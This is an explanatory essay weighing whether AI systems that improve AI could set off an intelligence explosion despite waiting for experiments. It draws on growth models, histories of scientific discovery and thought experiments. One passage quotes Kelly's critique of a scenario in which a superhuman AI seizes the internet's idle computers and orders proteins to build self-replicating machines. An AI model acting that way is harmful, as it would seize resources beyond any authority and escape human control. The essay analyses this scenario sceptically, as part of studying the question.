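# Could AI that improves itself set off an intelligence explosion if research must wait for experiments and observations?

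## The self-improvement loop and the argument that observation limits it

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. If each generation speeds up work on the next, AI progress could keep getting faster, which is called an intelligence explosion. Better AI supplies more and better thinking, but research also needs results from experiments, instruments, people and factories, which may not speed up as AI improves. One objection is that science advances in bursts that follow new observations, so an AI that thinks faster would only start waiting for the next observation sooner.

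The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

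He takes the step just before that word for granted. A machine that can design a better one might improve on itself only slightly, and its successor might improve by even less. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as a question about the returns on reinvested thinking. He calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, a name he takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. It holds that, among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If the increases shrink fast enough from one round to the next, the machines' intelligence levels off.

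Good's argument also relies only on thinking. However, he did not believe that thinking alone would be enough to build the first ultraintelligent machine. In his summary, he wrote that people would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought to build it. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, but he declined to guess on what principles. The objection from observation raises the question of whether those machines would have to find anything out first, and how long that might take.

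### One round of AI research

A round of the loop begins with an idea, such as a change in how a language model weighs its training examples. A person or an AI writes the code. The team then trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares their scores on text that neither was trained on. Based on the results, the team drops the idea, combines it with others or tries it at a larger size. After many such trials, the team does the full training run, which produces the model that the company uses and sells. That model then takes over some of the thinking and coding in the next round.

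*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a small version of this loop. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and starts again. It can work out what to rewrite by thinking, but timing the code is a form of observation. Claude could skip the timing only if it could work out in advance exactly how fast a program would run on a particular chip.

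Each round of self-improvement depends mainly on two inputs, research labour and experimental compute. Research labour is the thinking and coding, whether done by people or AI. Experimental compute is the computing power used for trial runs and tests, as opposed to training the released model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Companies run these trials because results from small models help predict how large ones will behave. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4, some of whose properties OpenAI predicted from runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI still needed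 those small runs to make the prediction and the full run to test it.

Published research suggests that AI systems cannot yet improve very far just by thinking harder about their own answers. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that every improvement loop depends on the signal that defines "better". Training a model on its own output works where something can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, but the results degrade elsewhere. Almost all the newer systems that revise their own drafts rely on an outside check for criticism, such as running the code or looking up a source. The survey covers published research, so it only partly shows what the leading companies do.

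By late 2026 AI does much of the work in the middle of the round. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Performance is uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

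### Observations made on computers and observations from outside

Some sceptics argue that self-improvement must eventually stop if the loop receives no outside input. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares such a loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound collapses into noise. The comparison fits a model that only rereads its own text. It fits a research loop with trial runs much less well, because a trial run produces a result that nobody, including the AI, knew beforehand, even though it runs on a computer in the same data centre.

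The objection from observation changes a good deal depending on whether it means observations from outside the model or from outside the data centre. Trial runs, benchmark scores, timings and proof checks come from outside the model, but they are made on computers and can settle whether one training method beats another. Finding out what users want, how a protein behaves in a cell or whether a new way of etching transistors works requires people, laboratories and chip factories. Anthropic makes the same point about medicine, where more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

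Observations from outside are usually slower as well. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three loops, in which AI improves AI software, AI improves chip designs, and AI and robots build more chips. The software loop has delays too, mainly the training of a new top model, which they estimate takes about three months. But fitting new technology into chip factories and producing a stock of new chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. They also note that hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world.

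Unlike other waits, the computer-based ones can be shortened directly by AI research. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many trials of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues put the gain between 2019 and 2026 at a factor of 700, measured by the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Forethought imagines algorithms improving until a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, so that every researcher with a laptop could run that experiment. But researchers may not want to repeat experiments of the old size. If the informative experiments are always the ones near the size of the latest models, researchers will use each gain in efficiency to run bigger trials instead of more of them. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the things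 that nobody has yet measured well.

### When faster progress keeps getting faster

Suppose a company gives every researcher an AI assistant that doubles their output. Progress speeds up once, then continues at the new pace. For progress to keep accelerating, the faster research has to produce a better assistant, which then has to speed up research again. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate of AI capability keeps rising while human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed.

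Diminishing returns work against the self-improvement loop: researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more effort. Forethought sets the two forces against each other in a toy model. One AI worker writes one paper a month, and each paper stands for a fixed amount of progress. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two workers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. If the second doubling instead requires three papers, and each later one requires 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1.1, and so on. These times add up to eight months, by which point the toy model has gone through infinitely many doublings.

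That endpoint is a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity would reach infinity by a definite date. Physical limits would stop any real system before then. Progress can also accelerate without leading to a singularity. If doubling times shrank toward a floor of one month without ever reaching it, progress would keep accelerating but would not reach infinity by any date. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the singularity, which is narrower than the usual sense.

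Both versions of the toy model contain diminishing returns. They differ in whether the effort needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce, and the break-even point is where that effort exactly doubles each time. Economists express this with the returns to research, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, though growth models with scarce experiments complicate the formula. Software can still improve a great deal while progress slows. In Forethought's example, with returns of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, it improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

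Speed also depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes one AI system to help build a better one. Yudkowsky uses the example of the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. He offers this as an illustration, not as evidence about AI, but the same arithmetic applies. The same gain per round can produce slow or very fast growth, depending on how long each round takes.

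The workers in the toy model never wait for an experiment. Forethought addresses this omission separately and says the two main obstacles are that fixed hardware limits the number of trial runs and that a full training run takes months. It expects both to slow the loop but thinks workarounds could plausibly keep it going. The objection from observation is, in effect, that these workarounds would not be enough.

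### The phase argument

Stated with premises, the objection runs as follows.

1. Discoveries cluster after new instruments or new data arrive.
2. Between these arrivals, extra thinking yields less and less.
3. New instruments and data take calendar time, and thinking cannot shorten that time much.
4. AI research is a field of this kind.

According to the phase argument, self-improving AI would advance in spurts, stalling between them while it waited for something new to observe.

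AI's own history gives mixed evidence on whether discoveries cluster. Anthropic grants that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. But it describes steady incremental gains in between, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which doesn't look much like a stall. Forethought leaves open whether rapid growth in hardware made advances like the Transformer possible. If it did, bigger computers did for AI what the telescope did for astronomy, and the clustering premise gains some support from the field most relevant to the argument.

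For the phase argument to work, returns to thought without new observations must fall faster than AI can add research labour. In the toy model, progress still accelerates when each improvement takes 50% more labour than the last, provided that the supply of labour doubles in the meantime. Philosophical arguments about how much more can be learned from old data bear on whether returns fall fast enough, as do AI's results in fields such as mathematics, which need few new measurements, and statistical estimates of the returns to research.

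Whether thinking can shorten the wait depends partly on how long training runs, data collection and chip factories take, which can be looked up. It also depends on how many waits a researcher needs. Forethought suggests that abundant AI labour could catch bugs before a run starts, pick more informative experiments and stop each run as soon as the answer is clear. Experimental research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, would then replace some of the experiments. Controlled tests can measure how many experiments this saves.

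The premise about AI research looks the most open to doubt of the four. Someone can accept the phase argument for astronomy or medicine and still doubt that it applies to AI research, where the main instrument is a computer and discoveries let researchers do more with the same computing power. Measurements inside AI companies and growth models in which experiments are scarce bear directly on this question. The phase argument could also hold for AI hardware but fail for AI software, because chip-making depends on physical experiments much as other sciences do.

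Even a clear pattern of spurts and stalls would not prove the phase argument, because stalls can have other causes. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI progress could come in "growth spurts" if AI sped up work on one component of a training system but not on another, because the neglected component would eventually limit the whole system. A component can also reach a ceiling. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. A stall could be attributed to missing observations only if extra research labour failed to end it and new data or more experiments did.

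## Historical evidence on whether discoveries wait for new instruments

The phase argument starts from the historical claim that discoveries cluster after new instruments or new data arrive. Historians and philosophers have long debated the related question of whether tools or ideas do more to advance science. The phase argument depends more narrowly on cases in which researchers had the ideas, or could soon have had them, but a missing tool held them up. Cases in which data were available for decades before anyone understood them count against it.

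### Revolutions in ideas and revolutions in tools

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian, gave the best-known account of science moving in bursts. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described long periods of "normal science", when researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework of theories, methods and model solutions, which he called a paradigm. If enough results accumulate that don't fit the paradigm, the field enters a crisis, which ends when researchers adopt a new one.

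Oxygen was one of Kuhn's main examples. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 but took it for ordinary air with less phlogiston, a substance that chemists then thought burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier, who could do much the same experiments, came to see it as a distinct gas and rebuilt chemistry around it. For Kuhn, discovering a new kind of thing means finding out both that it exists and what it is, so collecting the gas was not enough to count as discovering it. If new ideas usually start bursts of discovery, a faster thinker could end many stalls without a new instrument.

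The philosopher Schindler tested part of this account on the physics Nobel Prizes from 1972 to 2024. He found support for Kuhn's premise that a discovery requires a substantially correct concept of the thing discovered, and for Kuhn's distinction between things that theory had predicted and things that surprised researchers.

Freeman Dyson, a theoretical physicist, thought that new tools had driven more scientific revolutions than the new concepts Kuhn described. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), he counted six major revolutions driven by concepts over the past 500 years, besides quantum mechanics, and about twenty driven by tools. He wrote that a new concept explains old things in a new way, while a new tool reveals new things that need explaining. His examples of tools were Galileo's telescope and X-ray diffraction, which helped reveal the structure of DNA. Science News' *New vistas* describes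 the same pattern in radio astronomy and gravitational waves, where scientists rush into the field when a new technique offers fresh data. Dyson's count was informal, with no stated rule for what makes a revolution, so the ratio is weak evidence.

The historian Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) traces two lines of detectors in twentieth-century particle physics. Cloud chambers, photographic emulsions and bubble chambers produced pictures, and physicists who used them hoped for one clear enough to prove that a particle existed. Geiger counters, spark chambers and wire chambers produced counts, and their users argued from statistics. The two groups had different skills and often distrusted each other's evidence, until electronic detectors combined pictures with counting in the 1970s and 1980s.

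Galison argued that breaks in theory, experiment and instruments need not happen at the same time. Physicists changed theories without changing their chambers, and vice versa. This is a problem for the phase argument as well as for Kuhn. If the breaks happen at different times, one part of a field can stall without the whole field stalling.

### Krauss's study of 761 discoveries

In *Redefining the scientific method* (2024), Alexander Krauss tried to use counts rather than individual examples as evidence. He assembled 761 major discoveries, including all 533 that won a science Nobel Prize from 1901 to 2022. The other 228 come from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries across fields and periods.

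For each discovery, he coded what the researchers had done in the main publication, which for laureates is the prize-winning paper. A paper counted as using observation if it described collecting observational data, as using experiment if the researchers ran one, and as testing a hypothesis if they proposed an explanation and assessed it. It counted as using a "sophisticated" method or instrument if they applied a complex technique or device that extends people's cognitive or sensory abilities.

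Observation appeared in 94% of the discoveries, hypothesis tests in 81% and experiments in 75%, but only 71% had all three. Every Nobel-winning discovery, however, used a sophisticated method or instrument. Statistical methods contributed to 62% of all the discoveries. Krauss concludes that discoveries share the use of tools rather than the textbook sequence of observing, hypothesising and testing.

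The coding behind the 94% does not separate new observations from old ones. For example, Krauss classes the structure of DNA as an observational discovery, and James Watson and Francis Crick worked it out partly from X-ray images that Rosalind Franklin's laboratory had already made. Those images were only months old, but a discovery made from decades-old data would also fall in the 94%. The figure looks like the best one here for the phase argument, since it leaves only about 45 discoveries that people made without observing anything, but it does not show how many of the rest needed new observations.

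In *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, Krauss (2025) later extended the claim from discoveries to whole fields. He traced the origins of more than 350 fields and found that a new method or tool had made each one possible. Statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each opened more than ten fields. He concluded that how fast new fields open depends mainly on how fast new tools are made. About a quarter of the fields, such as laser physics and X-ray crystallography, are themselves the new method, so the finding is nearly true by definition for them.

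Shares alone can't establish whether discoveries cluster in time. Krauss studied their timing in a 2026 paper in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, which AcademicJobs' *Nature study tools drive science discoveries and predict breakthroughs* summarises. In the 1800s, discoveries came an average of 30 years after the invention of the tool that made them possible. Since 1975, 51% have come within four years. Among Nobel-winning discoveries, 25% came from researchers who invented the tool and then used it, and 47% from researchers who adopted someone else's. In the remaining 28%, the tool itself was the discovery.

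Even accidental discoveries seem to follow new tools. Krauss (2026), in *Predictable serendipity*, found reports of a lucky moment in about one in six major discoveries. These commonly came soon after a new tool, when other researchers with the same tool could have made the same finding. His examples include the spectrograph that detected the first planet outside the solar system and the discharge tube that revealed X-rays. The X-ray case fits less well. Wilhelm Röntgen noticed the rays in 1895, but physicists had been experimenting with tubes of this general kind since around 1870. For some twenty years, X-rays went undiscovered mostly because nobody had followed up what the tubes were doing.

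### Needing a tool and waiting for one

Krauss found that discoveries need a tool, while Schindler, who studied prize-winning physics that overlaps with Krauss's sample, found that they need the right concept. Both can be right, since every discovery in Krauss's sample also needed somebody to have an idea. The phase argument depends on which requirement was met last, and a list of requirements does not show that.

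The time lags between tool and discovery come closer to showing this, and for the nineteenth century they are evidence against the phase argument. If a tool existed for 30 years before the discovery, something else was missing, perhaps an idea, money, a better version of the tool or someone willing to try it.

The short lags since 1975 fit the argument better, but they need to be compared with the lags that chance would produce. Suppose a field gets a useful new tool every eight years, its researchers always use the newest one, and discoveries come at random times. Half of the discoveries would then fall within four years of a new tool, which is almost exactly what Krauss found. Faster toolmaking would shorten the lags even if discoveries didn't cluster after new tools. Growth in the number of scientists would also shorten them, since more people would be trying out each tool. If that second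 explanation is right, extra research labour speeds up the discoveries that each tool makes possible. AI would presumably do the same and so reach the end of each phase earlier, as the phase argument predicts.

Krauss's definition of a tool causes a different problem because it covers mathematics and statistics as well as microscopes. The Nash equilibrium, a central idea in game theory, and Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes therefore both count as depending on a tool, although neither involved observation or experiment. It is hard to think of a modern scientific paper that would not count. Such a broad definition may suit Krauss's purpose of persuading universities and funders to support toolmaking. But the phase argument is about waiting for experiments and observations, and a statistician can invent a new test without waiting for either.

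The sample also contains only successes, so to judge whether new methods lead to great discoveries, we need to know how common they are in ordinary research. *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026) used a machine-learning classifier to find papers whose main contribution was a new method among more than 3 million published between 1980 and 2019. These made up 30% to 50% of papers at every citation level, from the most cited 1% to the least cited 1%. The share among Nobel-winning discoveries is 28%. The comparison is rough because the definitions and periods differ, but it doesn't suggest that new methods are more common among the greatest discoveries than in ordinary research.

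The same paper contains some of the better evidence for a burst. The share of methods papers rose from about 20% to 40% over the four decades, but not steadily. Among the most cited 1% of papers, it had been growing by 0.11 percentage points a year, then grew by 3.42 points a year between 1988 and 1991. Krauss and colleagues connect the jump to cheap personal computers, statistical software and digital laboratory instruments. So a new instrument, the computer, does seem to have set off a burst of new methods, many of them software.

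Nobel Prize-winning discoveries are a selective sample. Physics committees usually wait for experiments to confirm a theory, so a theory tends to enter the sample only after an instrument has supported it. Einstein, for example, won for the photoelectric effect, not relativity. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics or computer science, where tools in the narrow sense matter less. *A Nobel opportunity for interdisciplinarity* (2018) shows that the winning papers are not representative of research even within the prize fields. Those in medicine, for example, are all close to the core of the life sciences. Recent work is also scarce because almost half of laureates now wait more than 20 years for the prize, according to an article in Scientific American. The post-1975 discoveries in the sample therefore won recognition fairly quickly, which may well favor discoveries that a new instrument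 makes obvious.

Selection probably also explains much of Krauss's case against Kuhn. In *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, Krauss reports that scientists have abandoned only 1% of the major discoveries and none of the major instruments or fields, which he takes as evidence that science accumulates rather than passing through revolutions. But committees that wait decades to recognize a discovery, and books that list the greatest discoveries, are unlikely to include many that turned out to be wrong. Such lists include oxygen but not phlogiston. The science writer Philip Ball, by contrast, writes that over the long term science hardly looks like a steady accumulation of great discoveries.

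*Transcience*, a chapter from the Santa Fe Institute's press, describes a pattern that fits these findings better than either extreme. Fields intermittently reach points where their own methods can take them no further, and they have needed new ideas, techniques and devices from other fields to get past those points. The stalls are therefore real, but a researcher who knows the neighbouring fields well can sometimes end one.

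### Mercury and the Higgs boson

Mole's *Has Science Outgrown the Nobels?* quotes an editorial that contrasts Einstein's work on relativity, done in his spare time, with the decades it takes to discover a Higgs boson. We can use the dates of these two discoveries to ask what physicists were waiting for.

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, mostly because other planets pull on it. In 1859, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Newton's theory left about 38 arcseconds per century of this shift unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Simon Newcomb later corrected the figure to about 43. Astronomers looked for an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit, proposed a cloud of dust near the Sun, and tried changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity. In November 1915, Einstein derived the missing 43 arcseconds from general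 relativity without adjusting anything to fit.

His formula for the extra shift per orbit, in radians, is

24π³a² / (T²c²(1 − e²)).

Here a is half the longest diameter of the orbit, T is the time one orbit takes, e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle, and c is the speed of light. Astronomers in 1859 already knew all four numbers to within several percent. With the formula, they could have calculated the answer on one sheet of paper.

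Not all of those 56 years were thinking time, though. General relativity built on special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. That theory came out of James Clerk Maxwell's work on electromagnetism in the 1860s, which rested on decades of electrical experiments. A brilliant thinker in 1859 would have lacked some of this earlier work. The case is clearer from 1907, when Einstein wrote to a friend that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Over the next eight years, he mainly needed mathematics, and mathematicians had already developed the geometry of curved spaces that he used. In 1913, he and Michele Besso tested an earlier version of the theory on Mercury, using old data in place of a new experiment, and got 18 arcseconds, which is much too small. Faster thinking could have shortened most of those eight years.

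Other results took even longer to become useful. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* describes a 1907 paper on adsorption, the way dissolved substances stick to surfaces, which scientists began citing regularly only in the early 2000s. A 1958 recipe for graphitic oxide also went largely unnoticed until the 2000s. These papers became relevant because of new water purification technologies and the new material graphene, so even a reader who understood them perfectly in 1970 might not have had much use for them.

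The Higgs boson was predicted decades before it was detected. In 1964, several theorists, including Peter Higgs, published a mechanism by which particles could acquire mass, and Higgs pointed out that it implied a new particle. In July 2012, two teams at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, announced that they had found it. Thinking could not have replaced the collider, because the theory did not fix the particle's mass and physicists had developed alternative theories without a Higgs boson. Only about one proton collision in several billion produces a Higgs boson, so the teams also had to record an enormous number of collisions before they could distinguish it from the other particles produced.

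But physicists spent only part of those 48 years waiting for a machine to be built from a finished design. Steven Weinberg built the mechanism into a theory of the weak and electromagnetic forces in 1967, but Gerard 't Hooft did not show until 1971 that theories of this kind give sensible answers. As late as 1976, John Ellis, Mary Gaillard and Dimitri Nanopoulos surveyed how the particle might show up and advised against big searches for it, because nobody knew its mass. Money and politics later mattered too, and the US Congress cancelled a more powerful collider in 1993, after construction had begun.

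CERN's governing council approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, about seventeen and a half years before the discovery of the Higgs boson. Suppose much faster thinkers had reduced the time before approval to zero. This is a generous assumption, since the collider relied on magnets and computers that did not exist in 1964. The discovery would still have taken seventeen and a half years instead of 48, only about 2.7 times as fast. To do much better, they would have had to speed up construction.

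### How much of toolmaking is thinking

People have to think of new instruments before they can build them, whereas the phase argument treats instruments as something that thinkers wait for. *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) examines the origins of the ten tools that contributed to the most Nobel-winning discoveries, including the electron microscope, the particle accelerator and PCR, a technique for copying DNA. One or two people developed each tool. Six of the ten cost less than $1,000 in 2025 prices and the rest less than $10,000. Ernest Lawrence built his first working accelerator for about $25, or $467 in 2025 prices. The inventors had generally run into a limitation of an existing tool and set out to get around it.

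When a discovery needs only cheap materials, what delayed it was probably the lack of an idea, or of attention from someone able to have it. PCR, a method of copying DNA, supports this. According to its inventor, Kary Mullis, it required little more than a test tube, a few reagents and a source of heat. He developed it in the 1980s, although Kjell Kleppe and colleagues had described a similar method in 1971. The materials were harder to get in 1971, particularly the short strands of DNA that start the copying, so a lack of imagination doesn't explain all of the delay.

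A field can also take decades to adopt a method that another field already uses. Medical researchers ran an influential randomised controlled trial in 1948, which assigned patients to treatments by chance. According to Krauss (2024), in *How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge and the field's influential empirical methods*, economists did not take up the method until the early 2000s. Krauss argues that economists could advance faster by adopting methods from related fields. An AI that has read the literature of every field should be good at this.

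People may also need an argument before they trust a new instrument. *Studying early stage science*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts how Galileo demonstrated his telescope to scholars in Bologna in 1610. They had reason to doubt it, because its optics were poorly understood, it was hard to use, and some of what Galileo claimed to see contradicted accepted astronomy. Part of the work needed to make the telescope useful was therefore theoretical.

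But Krauss also found that the inventors of the ten tools relied on experiments as well as reasoning about the flaws in older tools. Ernst Ruska repeatedly refined his electron lenses until he had a working microscope. In Krauss's stages of toolmaking, researchers run into a limit, search their own and related fields for a way round it, and conceive a new tool if they find none. They then test and scale up prototypes before making discoveries with the new tool. Faster thinking helps most with the searching and conceiving. It helps less with prototypes, except by reducing the number that fail.

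Looking only at cheap prototypes also makes discovery seem easier than it is. Finding the Higgs boson took a far more expensive machine than Lawrence's early accelerator. LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves in 2015, has to measure changes in distance of about one ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. Rainer Weiss had worked out the main sources of noise in this kind of detector by 1972, but physicists then spent decades on prototypes, funding, construction and upgrades. Much of that work was thinking about how real mirrors and lasers behaved, and the researchers had to build them to find out.

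AI-generated layouts for physics experiments have already outperformed human designs, according to Leong's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* (2026). Nature's *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026), a review of Krauss's book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, suggests that helping to design instruments might be AI's most important contribution to science. If so, better AI would speed up the development of new instruments as well as the use of existing ones. The instruments would still have to be built, which takes years for the largest ones.

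### A much faster thinker

People did the thinking behind all of these discoveries, and their speed helped determine which step was slowest. Past waits are therefore an uncertain guide to the waits a much faster thinker would face. Such a thinker would presumably start with problems like Mercury's orbit in 1907, for which the data were already available, and with methods from one field that could be used in another. This could produce a burst of discoveries without new instruments. The historical record can't show how long the burst would last, because it leaves out discoveries that people could have made but didn't. Once the easier problems had been solved, more of the remaining ones would require new instruments, as the search for the Higgs boson did, and the speed of building and measuring would matter more than it ever did for human scientists. AI research would reach that point later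 if its next tools are mostly algorithms than if they are mostly chips.

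## Philosophical arguments about how far thinking can replace observation

The second premise of the phase argument is that extra thinking yields less and less until new observations arrive. If a much faster thinker could make a burst of discoveries from existing data, the argument depends on how soon that burst would end. Since 2008, writers and philosophers have debated this premise mostly through thought experiments. They disagree about how much a better thinker could learn from existing data and how quickly it could get more.

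### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave an early defence of the premise that research must wait for experiments and observations in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He criticised a scenario in which a superhuman AI takes over the internet's idle computers within hours and works out how to design proteins a few hours later. It emails orders to laboratories, and two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced machines. Kelly thought that people who found this plausible were confusing intelligence with work. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that clever enough thinking is all it takes to solve a problem.

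His main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading and thinking about the whole scientific literature, because it doesn't contain enough of the right data. Biologists would have to run more experiments on living things, and those experiments take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. In physics, he argues, even people 1,000 times smarter than today's best would "know nothing new" about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations don't remove the need to wait for experiments, since researchers have to check them against reality.

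The collider example bears directly on the second premise, but Kelly overstates it. The theoretical work behind the Higgs boson needed no collider, so smarter physicists would have finished it sooner and then waited for a collider to test it. The ageing example is mainly about how long new data take to arrive, which would matter even if everyone made perfect use of old data. The delay limits the speed of progress, not its final level. Kelly hoped that AI would make discovery much faster, and denied only that great results would follow within a day or a year. None of his examples comes from AI research.

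*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives cases in which people already had the materials or data they needed. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a six-by-seven-pixel portrait, which contained about 168 bits of data. The portrait is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants had seen Napoleon before and only needed the 42 pixels to pick him out from the faces they knew.

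*Think Twice* also argues that researchers could make experiments faster and smaller, run many at once and choose them better. One screening machine tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. But running experiments in parallel doesn't shorten any of them, so a thousand studies of how long mice live, run at once, still take as long as one. *Think Twice* also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. It gives no evidence for those numbers, but a simple example shows how greater intelligence could reduce the number of experiments needed and where that reduction stops.

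### A thousand hypotheses and ten experiments

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 hypotheses is true, that all are equally likely at the start, and that each experiment gives a reliable yes or no. A researcher who tests them one at a time needs about 500 experiments on average. A better researcher designs each experiment so that half the remaining hypotheses predict a yes and half predict a no. This reduces the number of possible hypotheses from 1,000 to 500, then to 250, and after ten experiments only one is left.

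No level of intelligence can guarantee finding the right one of 1,000 hypotheses with nine yes-or-no experiments, because nine results can come out in only 2⁹ = 512 different ways. For N hypotheses, the minimum number of experiments that guarantees an answer is log₂ N, rounded up. In this example, skill can therefore cut the number of experiments by a factor of 50, but no further.

The possible saving is larger for larger problems. With a million hypotheses, testing one at a time takes about 500,000 experiments, while ruling out half of the remaining hypotheses each time takes 20. But few researchers are as inefficient as the first method. Someone whose experiments each have a one-in-ten chance of a yes would solve the original problem in about 20, and a perfect mind would need about half as many. How many experiments AI could save therefore depends on how well people already choose them.

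Noise raises the floor. If each result has a probability p of being wrong, even the best possible researcher needs on average about

log₂ N / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

One noisy result carries 1 − H(p) bits of information. Identifying the right one of 1,000 hypotheses therefore takes at least about 19 experiments if 10% of results are wrong, 84 if 30% are wrong and 343 if 40% are wrong. Skill can still reduce the number of experiments needed. With 10% errors, a researcher who repeated each of the ten experiments nine times and took the majority result would need 90 to be 99% sure of the answer, while the best strategy would need a little over 20.

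The floor applies to the number of experiments, whereas the phase argument is about waiting time. The researcher could number the hypotheses from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and use each experiment to test whether a different digit of the correct hypothesis's number is 1. No experiment depends on another's result, so all ten can run at once. If each takes a month, the researcher has the answer in one month instead of ten, but still has to run ten experiments.

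With enough equipment, the unskilled researcher could also finish in a month by running 999 experiments side by side. In that case, skill saves money but not time. Skill does save time when equipment is scarce, as when trial training runs share a fixed stock of chips. If ten trials run at once on the same chips, each gets a tenth of the computing power, so the last one finishes no sooner than if they had run one after another.

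Old data are less useful in one respect, because nobody can redesign a finished experiment. Suppose an archive holds the results of 200 tests, each of a single hypothesis out of 1,000. There is a 20% chance that it contains the answer. Otherwise 800 hypotheses remain, and further thought about the archive cannot rule out any of them. In this case the second premise is exactly right, and the returns to thinking fall to zero. Ten well-chosen new experiments would settle the matter. Yudkowsky writes in a footnote that results in computer science suggest that learners who choose their own questions learn at fundamentally different rates from those who only see answers to questions already asked.

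The example assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and that someone can build an experiment that splits the list in half. In real research, the hypothesis or the apparatus for the experiment may be missing. Thinking can supply the hypothesis, but it can only partly make up for a lack of apparatus.

### How much people leave in their data

Yudkowsky thinks people have barely begun to use the data they already have. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars begin to flicker, sending a message at one bit a second. The message is a series of pictures of about four million bits each, sent ten years apart. The people in the story are much cleverer than real people, and by studying each picture for a decade they infer the physics of the world it shows. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein was far from using his data efficiently. He adds that a superintelligence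 watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still have preferred Newton's theory.

He accepts that one bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, which also sets the minimum in the halving example. He claims that this limit is far above anything people achieve. The scientists in his story also get stuck, though. After years of work on the first picture, they still have two rival theories, and bringing in brilliant students who have never seen the data doesn't help. The second picture distinguishes the theories within its first 128 bits.

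The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that video of a falling apple would not be enough. All masses attract each other, but a video of two apples falling side by side would seem to show that they don't. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, with nothing else acting on them, would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, which no webcam could detect and any draught would hide. To measure the attraction between metal balls, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. More video would soon stop adding information, because each extra frame mostly repeats the earlier ones.

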